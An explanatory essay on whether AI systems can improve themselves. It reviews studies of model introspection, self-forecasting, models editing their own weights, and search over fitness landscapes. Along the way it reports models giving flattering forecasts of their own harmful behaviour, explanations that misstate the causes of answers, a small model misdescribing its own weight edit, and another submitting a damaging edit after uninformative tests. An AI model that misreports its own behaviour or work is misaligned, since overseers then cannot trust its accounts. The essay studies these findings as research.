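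*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether smaller open models can detect changes to their own internal activity. The researchers injected a concept into a model's activity at one of ten positions in a text and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". Three models were correct 44 to 66 per cent of the time on average, against 10 per cent for guessing among the positions, although the researchers had first selected the concepts that each model located best. They traced the answers to attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. A group of 32 heads influences whether the model reports a change, and one or two heads in a later layer help select the position. When the researchers redirected the attention of those later heads to another position, the models most often named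 that position instead. The reports therefore have real internal causes, but the mechanism is small and specialised.

The information a model uses to report on its own activations may also be very easy to find. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered the activations for one of nine sentences in OLMo 3 32B, whose developers have published versions from every stage of training. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to identify the altered sentence from the model's activations. Early in pretraining, the probe was right 98.3 per cent of the time, while the model's own answers were no better than chance. By the end of the base model's training, its answers were right 89.6 per cent of the time. Even in a network with random weights, the probe was right 37.2 per cent of the time, against 11 per cent for guessing. Training thus taught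 the model to report a trace that was there from the start, so its success is little evidence that it can access subtler parts of its computation. Its accuracy also depended on where the activations were altered, and was only 37.7 per cent in the finished base model when the researchers made the change six layers later.

A state can also influence a model strongly without appearing in its reports. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes injecting a "pain" state that changed a model's behaviour and that a classifier could read at the point where the model forms its answer. After training, the model could name the state without error. But without that training, when asked about the state, it reported pain at most 2.2 percentage points more often than it did after control injections.

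### Describing its own tendencies

A self-improving system would need to know how it tends to behave as well as its state at one moment. For example, it would need to know how often it gives up a correct answer when a user objects. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this kind of self-knowledge in smaller models and in Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In nine evaluations of behaviour such as lying under pressure and misusing tools, they measured how often a model showed the behaviour under different conditions, then asked for forecasts of those rates. A correlation of 1 would mean that the forecasts rose and fell exactly in line with the measured rates, and 0 would mean that they were no guide to them.

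| Basis of the forecast | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's forecast about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's forecast about itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's forecast about capable AI agents in general, with the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' forecasts about themselves, with the same questions, averaged | 0.35 |
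| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

The models forecast their own behaviour by applying a theory of how AI assistants behave. Each model's forecasts fitted the behaviour of other models almost as well as its own. The one consistent effect of asking about "you" was a more flattering answer. Where a high rate of a behaviour would be harmful, models put their own rate about 15 percentage points below that of AI agents in general.

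The frontier models were not measurably better at forecasting their own behaviour from a description, though the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a small gain. Models also showed no special access to their own workings when Blandfort and Pawar gave them their own measured results from other conditions. The correlation was 0.19, compared with 0.28 for a separate model given the same results. Forecasts based on the exact questions contained a little information that other models' behaviour did not, but this could come from reading the questions well.

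These results are compatible with the successes of Binder and Lindsey. A model computes its answer to one prompt in a single run, so it can use the same computation to predict that answer. But how often it gives in to users over thousands of conversations is a pattern that exists only across runs, and Blandfort and Pawar note that no single run has to contain a representation of it.

### Why stated reasons can differ from causes

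When a user asks a model why it gave an answer, the model generates more text. The computation behind this explanation may not have access to whatever produced the answer. Ordinary training does little to make the explanation accurate, because it rewards plausible and useful text, and a plausible reason is often easier to produce than the true one.

Researchers can test whether a model's explanation gives the real cause of its answer by planting a hint in the prompt, such as a suggested answer to a multiple-choice question. If the model's answer changes when they remove the hint, the hint was a cause. Zou and colleagues recount that Miles Turpin and colleagues used such hints in 2023 and found that a model's explanation can misstate the cause of its answer.

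A model's behaviour can also have hidden causes that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) searched for surprising behaviour in responses to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find out what caused it. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short function with two inputs named `max` and `min`. With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns values from 2 to 11, but Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 attempts, typically as 2 to 9. When the researchers renamed the inputs to `a` and `b`, the error occurred only once in 30 attempts. The original names had misled the model, but its answers didn't show this, and it became clear only through experiment.

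Whether a model's explanation draws on the real cause may depend on where in its network the relevant information is stored. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, fine-tuned Qwen3-32B to make choices on behalf of 100 fictional characters. Each character gave different weights to five attributes of a product, such as the noise and price of a washing machine. The training examples contained only the choices, not these weights. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model how much each attribute had mattered and compared its reports with the weights implied by its choices.

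Early in training, the model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the secret weights, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. Later those figures rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained the model to report anything. By then the information about preferences had moved five or six layers earlier in the network, perhaps to where the parts that put things into words could use it. Consistent with this, a smaller model with 14 billion parameters reported more accurately when the researchers restricted training to its early layers. Smaller models trained in the ordinary way learned to choose well but not to report accurately, and in two of them the reports tended to contradict the choices.

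Atkinson and colleagues next looked for a way to detect accurate reporting without reading the reports. In 32 pairs of fine-tuned models, each pairing an accurate reporter with an inaccurate one, they measured which of the added weights mattered for choosing and which for reporting. The similarity between the two patterns averaged 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. Switching on only the weights that mattered most for one task also reproduced much more of the other task in the accurate reporters than in the inaccurate ones. This is good evidence that the accurate reporters' reports and choices have a shared cause. But the two groups' scores overlap, so the method cannot yet show whether an individual model reports accurately. Real decisions are also rarely as simple as a weighted sum of five attributes.

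### From reporting a state to predicting a change

A system that reports an unusual activation, or even its true reasons for a choice, describes its current state, but self-improvement depends on predicting the effects of a change. Similarly, a patient can report pain accurately without knowing which drug will relieve it.

The simplest change is an edit to the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models to predict whether a given edit would alter their own behaviour, and the models improved even on kinds of prompts absent from training. The researchers found no sign that this improvement came from privileged access. They also gave an outside model three tools for reading a target model's activations, but none improved its predictions. The tools' outputs usually included both the relevant feature of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but almost never the causal link between them.

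*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) gives more support for privileged access. It describes training models to predict how their output would change if someone deleted part of the input or added a particular pattern to their activations. In the deletion task, Llama-3.1-8B was exactly right 63.8 per cent of the time when predicting its own output and 58.1 per cent when predicting Qwen3-8B's. The difference is modest, and may arise only because Qwen is harder to predict.

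A self-model saves little when testing prompt edits, because a researcher can make the edit and run the model again. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a complete investigation, with several such experiments, at one or two dollars. Prediction is more useful when a trial is expensive, such as when the proposed change is a new set of training data. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) gives a language model the harder task of reading a dataset and predicting how training on it would change a system's behaviour, even on prompts unrelated to the data.

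*From Data to Behavior* (2026) presents a method for forecasting such side effects without training the model. Simple checks of the data's words and meaning did not detect one unintended behaviour in Qwen2.5-32B. The method predicted that this behaviour would appear in 23.2 per cent of responses after training, but it appeared in 63.4 per cent. On a smaller Qwen model, forecasting the same behaviour took about 18 per cent of the computing time that training took, and forecasting another took about 27 per cent. Such forecasts are good enough to reject some datasets before training, but too inaccurate to replace testing the trained model.

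Training a model to predict its own behaviour can also change that behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models learned to predict some of it, but the fine-tuning also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described their earlier behaviour. Further rounds of measurement and training might bring the predictions into line with the new behaviour, but each round would add to the resources needed to build the self-model.

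Changes to a harness avoid much of this difficulty because any capable model can read the harness's code. Predicting the effect of an edit still takes programming skill, but it doesn't require access to the model's activations.

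## Must a system understand itself in order to improve itself?

Yudkowsky's seed AI had to understand its own code before it could improve it, and Zhang and colleagues conjecture that self-improvement stalls without some understanding of this kind. One reason to think so is that a system without it would have to rely on lucky changes, which may soon run out. Someone who swaps car parts at random might fix a fault but is unlikely to build a better engine.

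The argument against requiring self-understanding is that blind change has already achieved a great deal. Evolution produced brains without predicting what any mutation would do. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a language model's weights during training, predicts only how a tiny change to each weight would affect the error on the current examples. It doesn't require knowing what any weight is for, and the researchers who run it usually don't know.

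Testing can therefore replace a self-model, but each improvement then takes more attempts, and the system can improve only at tasks that someone can score. *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveys 45 recent systems and finds that 69 per cent improved against a target that a machine can check, such as a test suite or an answer key. It also counts 55 working improvement loops across 22 fields, all but two of them in fields where a test, a simulation or a repeat of a published result can settle whether the work is right. It finds none in economics, history or philosophy, although models answer factual questions in those fields about as well as in many where self-improvement has worked.

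### A model that edits its own weights

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (November 2026) gave a language model the means to study and change its own mechanism. They asked Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, to become better at competition mathematics by editing those weights. The software around the model, which they call the framework, blocked all training, so the model had to write each change as code.

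A session began with the model's graded answers to 256 practice problems. In each later turn, the model could run Python code that read or replaced weights, request practice answers with or without its current edit, or request its hidden states (the activations that pass from one layer to the next). It could make up to 20 requests for answers or hidden states and run code up to 200 times. The edits affected only the version under test, so the model doing the reasoning stayed the same.

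To judge an edit, the framework ran a paired test. It gave the same problems to the edited and unedited versions, with the same random seeds (the numbers that control the element of chance in choosing tokens). For each problem *i*, let *d*ᵢ be the fraction of answers that were right with the edit minus the fraction that were right without it. The estimated gain is *D*, the average of *d*ᵢ over all *m* problems, and its standard error is

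√( Σ(*d*ᵢ − *D*)² / (*m*(*m* − 1)) )

Comparing results problem by problem removes the variation caused by differences in their difficulty. A gain of less than about two standard errors could easily be luck.

In an early session, about a third of the model's answers ran out of tokens, while nearly all the finished ones were right. The model read some of the unfinished answers and found that it had already reached a result but kept repeating that it was about to write it down. During these loops, its hidden states returned to almost the same values every 32 tokens. It calculated the direction in which the hidden states of a looping answer differed from those of a finished one, and removed half of that direction from ten weight matrices. The edit helped on ten looping problems that the model had picked but made almost no difference on a broader set of thirty, so the model withdrew it.

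Fan and colleagues then added a final check. Before the model could submit an edit, the framework tested it on practice problems that the model could not read during the session, and the model decided what to do with the result. In the first eight sessions with this check, the model found no edit worth keeping in three, withdrew an edit in two after the check showed a gain of only 0.2 points, and submitted an edit in the other three. The submitted edits raised accuracy by 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points on 490 unseen problems, with eight answers to each. The smallest gain could be chance, but the other two are very unlikely to be.

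The best edit raised accuracy from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. It added 0.5 to a setting called the time-step bias in all 48 of the model's linear-attention layers, which keep a running memory of the text. According to the model's explanation, this makes the memory fade faster, so long reasoning is less likely to get stuck.

### What the 6.6 points show

The edit reduced the share of answers that ran out of tokens from 33.6 to 26.1 per cent. If unfinished answers score zero, about 86 per cent of finished answers were right, both before and after the edit, so finishing more often can account for nearly the whole gain. The gain makes the model more useful, but it is little evidence that the model reasons better.

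Each of Fan and colleagues' eight sessions started from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the one before. They emphasise that accuracy only rose over the sessions, but nothing prevented a worse edit from replacing a better one, so the steady rise depended on the order in which the sessions ran. Recursive self-improvement would also require the edited model to write the next edit, which it never did.

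The model decided whether to submit, but the evidence for that decision came from the framework, which graded answers against reference solutions and ran the final check. That check was imprecise. It measured the same 2.5-point gain for two edits that later gained 0.5 and 6.6 points.

In these sessions, the model learned about itself by reading its hidden states as numbers returned by a tool. An engineer or another model could have used that tool just as well, so this was not the kind of introspection that concept injection tests.

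Smaller models in the same family had the same tools and did much worse. Nine in ten of the 2B model's code snippets failed, and it wrote that it was "a text model without actual neural network weights" and made no edit. The 4B model ran 17 paired tests, in which the unedited version solved 40 to 50 per cent of the problems and the edited version solved none. It kept adding changes until it had altered 240 sets of weights, then withdrew them all. The 9B model mostly added random noise to its weights and tested the result only on problems it already failed, so its tests could not reveal any harm. It submitted the edit, and its accuracy on unseen problems fell from 47.5 per cent to zero.

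Fan and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to rewrite itself emerges with scale. Their evidence is weak because each smaller model had only one complete session, and the 27B model also withdrew its edit when it had the same token limit as the others. The smaller models also never had the final check, or the shorter tests that used less compute, that preceded the 27B model's best edits. But their failures do show that testing replaces understanding only if the system chooses informative tests and acts on the results. An external rule rejecting any edit that lowered the score on a fair sample of problems would have blocked the edit the 9B model submitted.

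### Would random edits have worked as well?

If many different changes would have stopped the looping, the 27B model's study of itself may have contributed little. Fan and colleagues compared its edits with the unedited model, but not with random edits. *Self-WSP* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) did compare a model's edits with random ones, using a much smaller related model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. The model was given a list of its sets of weights, chose one or two, looked at some of their values and proposed an edit. An outside program kept the edit if the model then solved more practice problems.

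The 0.8B model made large gains without understanding what it was doing. Its best edit to the original weights raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 11.8 to 61.0 per cent. It described the edit as reversing a mistaken multiplication of some weights by −1.9795, but the edit actually multiplied them by that number. For another edit, its entire explanation was "The cost of one chair is $11", copied from a practice answer. When the list was in layer order, 62 per cent of its edits went to the first layer.

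Ling and colleagues then replaced the model with a program that chose edits at random. They also re-tested edits that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had made to the same small model in an earlier experiment by Rikiya Takehi and colleagues. MATH500, the second test, has harder problems.

| Source of the edits | Best accuracy on GSM8K | Best accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.8% | 7.0% |
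| Random search | 32.8% | 13.6% |
| The 0.8B model, with the list in random order | 31.9% | 22.0% |
| The 0.8B model, with the list in layer order and larger practice tests | 61.0% | 24.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, with tools for analysing weights | 66.9% | 49.5% |

The fair comparison is between random search and the 0.8B model with the list in random order. The two did equally well on GSM8K. On MATH500, the model reached 17.3 per cent in one batch of runs and 22.0 per cent in a second. Random search found no improvement with the same number of attempts as the first batch, and needed about 70 per cent more attempts to reach 13.6 per cent. Ling and colleagues did not run random search with the list in layer order, so nobody knows whether it would have matched the 61.0 per cent.

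The original model's main fault is that it fails to finish about 90 per cent of the questions, usually because it repeats itself. Random edits do so well because almost any change that breaks the repetition helps. Even so, when Ling and colleagues applied 352 random edits one at a time, only 24 raised the GSM8K score by more than the usual random variation, and 78 lowered it by more than that.

GPT-6 Astra's best edit removed a direction it had calculated from the small model's activations, a change the random program could not have produced. Its lead was widest on MATH500, where random edits helped least. This fits the view that insight matters more when fewer random changes help, although GPT-6 Astra is also a far stronger model and worked with different tools and a different budget.

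Ling and colleagues also tested whether a model gets better at editing itself as it is edited. In some runs, the original model wrote every edit to the version that solved the problems. In other runs, each edited model wrote the next edit. The two setups did about equally well on average, so becoming better at mathematics had not made the model noticeably better at improving itself.

In *Recursive Self-Editing*, Zhang and Li (2026) tried the recursive version with a larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, which could analyse its own weights and activations. In each generation, the current model wrote eight candidate edits. The framework merged the one that gained most on 500 hidden problems, and the edited model wrote the next eight. The gains over five generations were 1.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.7 and 0 points. Over the same five generations, accuracy on a separate set of 500 problems rose from 76.30 to 77.75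 per cent.

Zhang and Li conclude that the edited model remains an effective editor. But the gains are small. The framework accepted any improvement above zero, and the 0.1-point step amounts to two more correct answers out of 2,000. Zhang and Li also did not run the loop with the original model writing every edit, which would show whether the improved editors contributed anything.

### Repairing a damaged copy

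Another experiment by Fan and colleagues gives better evidence for the value of insight, because it involved a fault that the small models' random changes never fixed. In a copy of the 27B model, they overwrote eight rows of one matrix, in layer 30 of 64, with noise 200 times as large as the usual spread of its weights. The copy then solved none of 200 test problems. The undamaged model had to repair the copy and was told only that some values were corrupt.

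The model first looked for the damage in the earliest layers, but its edits there showed no benefit in tests. It then compared the largest weight in each of more than a hundred matrices with the typical weight in the same matrix. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and no higher than 163 in any other. The model wrote a rule that cut every extreme weight down to 15 times the typical size, and applied it to the damaged matrix and 19 others.

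The repaired copy solved 33.0 per cent of the problems, compared with 58.5 per cent for the undamaged model. The repair also worked on tasks the model had not used to find it. On six sets of problems with images, the copy's accuracy rose from 7.3 to 70.2 per cent, against 84.3 per cent for the undamaged model.

The model's diagnosis correctly identified the damaged matrix but wrongly described the corruption as widespread. When Fan and colleagues applied the model's rule to the damaged matrix alone, the copy solved 55.0 per cent of the problems. When they applied it only to the other 19 matrices, the copy solved one problem in 200. A more accurate self-model would have recovered most of the remaining loss without further search.

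The smaller models recovered nothing when working on damaged copies of themselves. The 9B model's code printed a figure showing that the damaged matrix had about eight times the spread of any other, but the model did not mention it.

This fault was easy to diagnose. Fan and colleagues had made the noise so large because weaker noise barely affected the model, and the extreme values stood out in a simple statistic. The editor was also an undamaged model working on a damaged one. A system whose own reasoning was impaired would have to use that reasoning to find the fault.

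### Knowing how research works

An AI company can build a better model without understanding the weights of the current one, but its researchers need some idea of which experiments are worth running, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. This knowledge of the research process is a second kind of self-model, because it helps predict which changes to the research will lead to a better system.

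In an Anthropic essay, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark compare Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. The company collected 129 moments from real working sessions between January and March 2026 in which a researcher took a detour before getting back on track. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better step. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026.

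These figures do not mean that Claude has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff, because the company chose moments when the researcher went astray. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. A fair overall comparison would require knowing how often each kind of moment occurs, which the essay does not report. The judge also knew only the outcome of the researcher's choice, because nobody tested Claude's suggestions.

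The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is more informative because every model was tested on the same moments. It suggests that this second self-model is improving, at least at recognising a poor direction.

Claude's advantage is much clearer where a computer can score every attempt. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. A model can try a change, time it and try again, so it can make up for poor judgement with more attempts. This is harder when choosing a research project, because it may take weeks to find out that the choice was poor.

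### The complexity brake

In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that understanding gets harder as it advances, an effect they called the "complexity brake". They were answering Ray Kurzweil's prediction that machines would far surpass people by about 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarizes their argument that human-level AI needs new software, which requires understanding the brain in detail, finding a way to duplicate brains, or creating something equivalent from scratch. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their view that understanding the brain's structure is "getting harder as we learn more".

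Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied that people can model and simulate systems they do not understand. He had brain scanning in mind, but language models have since supported the general point, because gradient descent produced them without a detailed theory of the brain or of the networks themselves.

The need for self-understanding could still slow later rounds of self-improvement. If blind changes stop working, a system will need to understand its own design, and each successor may be harder to understand than the last. But AI tools for studying models are improving too. GPT-6 Astra traced the 0.8B model's failures to a single direction in two layers. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, the 27B model succeeded and the 9B model did not, even though the 27B model had three times as many weights to understand. In that model family, skill at analysis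 grew faster than the difficulty of the task.

That comparison may overstate the larger model's ability, because models of every size had the same obvious fault and the best repair was a single uniform change. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded by studying a far smaller network, whereas a system that improves itself has to analyse one at least as complex as itself. Even a small network can be hard to analyse if its faults are less obvious. GPT-6 Astra failed, for example, to improve Gemma 3 270M, which is smaller still but rarely gets stuck repeating itself.

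## When can small changes lead all the way to a better design?

An accurate self-model doesn't help a system that can't reach a better design. Evolutionary biologists studied this problem long before AI researchers did, because natural selection favours only changes that are useful now, even when a harmful change would lead to a later benefit.

In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright described evolution as movement over a landscape. Each point is a combination of genes, and its height is the reproductive success of organisms with that combination. Selection pushes a population uphill. Once the population reaches the top of a low hill, selection keeps it there, even if a much higher hill is nearby. Wright thought a species might escape by splitting into small groups, because chance has more influence in a small group and could carry one across a valley.

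The biologist John Maynard Smith asked in 1970 how selection could get from one working protein to another when nearly all possible proteins are useless. He compared the problem to a word game in which players turn WORD into GENE by changing one letter at a time, with a real word at every step: WORD, WORE, GORE, GONE, GENE. Most four-letter strings aren't words, but the game is possible because words often have other words as neighbours. Working proteins likewise form a connected network if each has, on average, more than one working neighbour. A protein made of 100 amino acids has 1,900 neighbours, because each amino acid can be replaced by any of 19 others. So about one neighbour in 1,900 has to work, however rare working proteins are among all possible ones.

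For a self-improving system, too, how common good designs are among all possible designs matters much less than how common they are among the neighbours of the current design. But a connected network isn't enough for improvement, because the designs along the path through it also have to get better.

### Smooth, rugged and neutral landscapes

On a smooth landscape, small changes make small differences to the score, and climbing from any starting point leads to the best design. A rugged landscape has many local optima. A landscape is neutral where neighbouring designs have the same score.

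Ruggedness arises when the value of one change depends on another. Suppose a new search tool would help an agent only if the agent's instructions explain how to use it. Adding the tool alone clutters the harness, and adding the instructions alone makes the agent call a tool that doesn't exist. A system that tests one change at a time would reject both, even though they would help together.

The biologist Stuart Kauffman built a simple model of this in the late 1980s, called the NK model. A design has *N* parts, each of which comes in two versions. Each part adds a random amount to the design's score, which depends on its own version and those of *K* other parts. With *N* = 10, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, designs, and each has ten neighbours that differ from it in one part.

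If *K* is 0, the parts don't interact, so the better version of each part is better whatever the other parts are. A system can therefore improve the parts one at a time, in any order, and always reach the single peak.

If *K* is 9, every part affects every other, and changing one part replaces all ten contributions with new random amounts, so the new score is unrelated to the old one. A design is a local optimum if it scores higher than its ten neighbours. Each of these eleven designs is equally likely to have the highest score, so a given design has a 1/11 chance of being a local optimum. On average, about 93 of the 1,024 designs are local optima, and only one of those is the best design.

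A climb on this landscape probably ends after about three steps, when none of the design's ten neighbours is better. An average design has about five better neighbours, and each step uphill roughly halves the share of designs that are better than the current one. The success rate *p* in the earlier calculation therefore roughly halves with each success until it reaches zero.

A system that can change several parts at once has fewer local optima to get stuck on, but more designs to test:

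| Parts a single step may change | Most tests needed per step | Chance that a design is a local optimum | Expected number of local optima |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1/11 | 93 |
| Up to 2 | 55 | 1/56 | 18 |
| Up to 3 | 175 | 1/176 | 6 |
| Up to 10 | 1,023 | 1/1,024 | 1 |

In the last row the search cannot get stuck, but only because it tests every design there is.

Real systems lie between no interaction and full interaction. *Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines searches in which a language model repeatedly rewrote algorithms, with up to 2,000 candidates in a run. It counts two algorithms as neighbours if the model produced one from the other. The landscapes were rugged, with many local optima of similar quality, but their shape depended on the task. In most of the routing and packing tasks, about 80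 per cent of the algorithms scored in the best fifth of the range. In a search for a formula to describe bacterial growth, 98 per cent were far from the best. In a task of driving a weak car up a hill, most algorithms did badly, a few did very well and almost none fell in between, so there were few partial successes to build on.

These maps include only the rewrites that the models happened to produce, so some apparent local optima may have better neighbours that the models never tried. The models, such as GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3, are also now old. Self-improvement may likewise stall because no better edit exists or because the model didn't try one. Zhang and Li's self-editing model made no gain in its fifth generation, but eight proposed edits are far too few to establish that no better edit existed.

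### The local-maximum objection

Chalmers thinks it unlikely that human-level intelligence is a local maximum, with no easy path from systems like us to more intelligent ones. His reason is that the space of possible minds has an enormous number of dimensions and therefore of paths. He adds that designers can notice a promising region some distance away and go straight to it instead of climbing step by step, which he calls "hill-leaping". He grants that climbing and leaping may both fail to reach some regions, but expects them to lead far beyond ordinary human abilities.

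Adding dimensions does not help by itself. With 20 fully interacting parts instead of 10, the chance that a given design is a local optimum falls from 1/11 to 1/21. But the number of possible designs grows to over a million, so the expected number of local optima rises from 93 to about 50,000. A typical climb is only about one step longer. Chalmers's argument requires dimensions in which a system can improve without disturbing everything else.

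The training of neural networks is the best evidence that such landscapes exist. Researchers once feared that gradient descent would often get stuck at poor local minima, where any small change to the weights increases the error. In 2014 Yann Dauphin and colleagues argued that saddle points are a more common obstacle. A saddle point is like a mountain pass, level at the point itself but sloping down in some directions and up in others. At a local minimum, the error must curve upwards in every direction. If each direction had an independent 50% chance of curving upwards, a level point in a space of 100 dimensions would be a local minimum about once in 10³⁰ cases. The directions are not independent, but Dauphin and colleagues found that in small networks, level points with a high error tended to have more downward directions.

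Later work supported this view but also limited it. In 2018 two groups found that they could connect separately trained networks by curved paths through the space of weights along which error stayed low. That year Itay Safran and Ohad Shamir also showed that poor local minima are common in some small networks but become much rarer when the network has slightly more units than it needs, so spare capacity seems to be what helps.

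These results concern the weights of a network whose structure and training data stay fixed. There is also no equivalent of gradient descent for choosing between two training methods or two harnesses.

### Sideways steps

Even when no single change would improve a system's design, some changes may leave it equally good. Biologists call a set of equally good designs connected by single changes a neutral network. A population can drift through such a network without getting worse, and each new design it reaches is one change away from a different set of designs, some of which may be better.

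Ordinary software has many neutral neighbours. In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) randomly deleted, copied or swapped pieces of code in 22 programs and ran each program's tests. On average, 36.8 per cent of the changes made no difference to the results, and the lowest figure for any program was 21.2 per cent. For example, if a sorting routine ends by sorting the left part of a list and then the right part, swapping those two instructions still leaves the list in order.

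A rough calculation shows how much neutral edits could help. Suppose a program has 1,000 possible edits, none of which improves it, and 368 of them are neutral. A search that never accepts a worse program can make one of the neutral edits and then try any other edit. If the order of the edits doesn't matter, it can reach about 300,000 programs that differ from the original by two edits. The search still has to test these programs, so finding an improvement can take many tests.

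Schulte and colleagues also tested whether neutral changes can be useful. They planted bugs in 11 programs and generated 5,000 neutral variants of each, without using the test that would reveal the bug. For eight of the programs, at least one variant passed that test. This is evidence that useful variants exist, but not that they are common, because one success among 5,000 variants was enough to count. A change can look neutral only because the tests are incomplete, so a system that drifts for a long time might accumulate damage that no test detects.

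### Stepping stones

Another way past a local optimum is to keep designs that score worse than the best one so far, in case they lead somewhere better. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley showed this with simulated robots in mazes. When they selected robots for getting close to the exit, the robots usually ended up in dead ends near it, and only 3 of 40 runs solved the hardest maze. When they instead selected robots for ending up somewhere new, regardless of distance to the exit, 39 of 40 runs solved it.

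Many later systems keep an archive of varied designs, any of which can be the starting point for the next change, and some agents that rewrite themselves do the same. An archive works only if the system tests designs that are not currently the best, and most of these never lead to a better one. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026), Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues studied 121 runs of 100 rounds each, in which a language model rewrote programs from a population or archive. The best program was typically only four to six edits from the original, and most of the rounds went to branches that contributed nothing to the best program.

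### Long jumps

Chalmers's hill-leaping needs a designer that can make many coordinated changes at once. A language model can do this in principle, since it can replace an entire program in one reply. GPT-6 Astra's best edit to the 0.8B model, which changed many weights together, was such a leap.

Language models do not always explore the full range of changes open to them. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had a model alter a small program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid result, whether or not it was better. In 87 per cent of 150 such chains, the model produced fewer than 20 different program structures, and its other changes only swapped details such as "left" and "right". Random edits produced about 143 structures per chain.

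Asking the models for "exploratory modifications" led to about 140 structures, while asking for "a small mutation" led to fewer than two. Models that reasoned before answering also explored more, and GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 225 structures. Nobody asked the models for better programs, so the experiment measures only how widely they search. Breadth still matters, because a system that keeps returning to familiar structures will miss any improvement that requires a new one.

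In the runs that Pelleriti and colleagues studied, the models' goal was to raise a score, but they still made mostly small edits. The most common edits adjusted numerical settings. Changes to a program's basic architecture were rarer, but had about 1.5 times the odds of improving the score. In a typical run, about 30 per cent of the lines that the model added were identical to lines it had deleted earlier.

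Pelleriti and colleagues then took programs from partway through the runs on mathematical problems and tuned their numerical settings with a standard optimisation method, using 24 tests for each. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best program from the entire run. In one geometry problem, the full run had reached a score of 0.521, while tuning an intermediate program produced a score of 0.886. The run had found a program with a good structure but had not tuned its settings well enough to reach a local optimum.

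### What evolution's path suggests

Short programs are far from general intelligence, and evolution provides the longest record of progress towards it. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argues that evolution's path to human intelligence did not get harder near the end. The brains of human ancestors grew at a steady or slightly accelerating rate. Human brains also look much like enlarged chimpanzee brains, so the last stage seems not to have required a new architecture. If each improvement had been much harder than the one before, he would also expect other species to have nearly caught up with humans.

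One objection is that selection for intelligence may have become much stronger, which would hide a growing difficulty. Yudkowsky answers with a standard result from genetics. In a population of 500,000, a mutation that raises reproductive success by 3 per cent has about a 6 per cent chance of spreading to everyone, which takes about 875 generations. If the advantage were a hundred times smaller, the chance would also be a hundred times smaller and the spread would take about 87,500 generations. If improvements to the brain had become that slight, evolution would almost have stopped. He concedes, however, that small gains in intelligence could still have brought large reproductive rewards if people strongly preferred the most intelligent mates.

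Another objection is that people could only find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, even if that took extraordinary luck. Yudkowsky replies that on a planet where several very unlikely steps all happened, they should be spread roughly evenly over its history. The few million years between *Australopithecus*, an early human ancestor, and modern humans are too short to plausibly include one. A very unlikely step could still have happened much earlier, such as the origin of complex cells.

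Yudkowsky also expects intelligent designers to reach designs that evolution can't. Freely rotating wheels are efficient but very rare in living things. Half a wheel is useless and evolution cannot plan ahead, whereas an engineer can imagine the whole wheel. He concludes that creating intelligence should be no harder for engineers than it was for evolution, apart from evolution's head start. He also concludes that an AI might begin to improve itself with less skill than a human computer scientist if it could try many more changes.

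The evolutionary record supports a path of small improvements from apes to humans. It contains nothing above human level, so it cannot rule out Chalmers's local maximum there. The comparison with engineers also depends on how much foresight helps. Yudkowsky cites an estimate that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ organisms lived before humans evolved, each tested over a whole life in the real world. Engineers will never run that many tests, so foresight has to make up the difference.

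### Few large insights or many small ones?

Hanson accepts that machines will probably surpass people at nearly every mental task, but doubts that one project could get there by finding a few key improvements. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he argues in a review of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* that "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many tasks. Being good at many tasks takes thousands of well-made modules, he says, so there is "no one place to improve it". He compares a single project inventing superintelligence to a medieval blacksmith forging all of modern industry.

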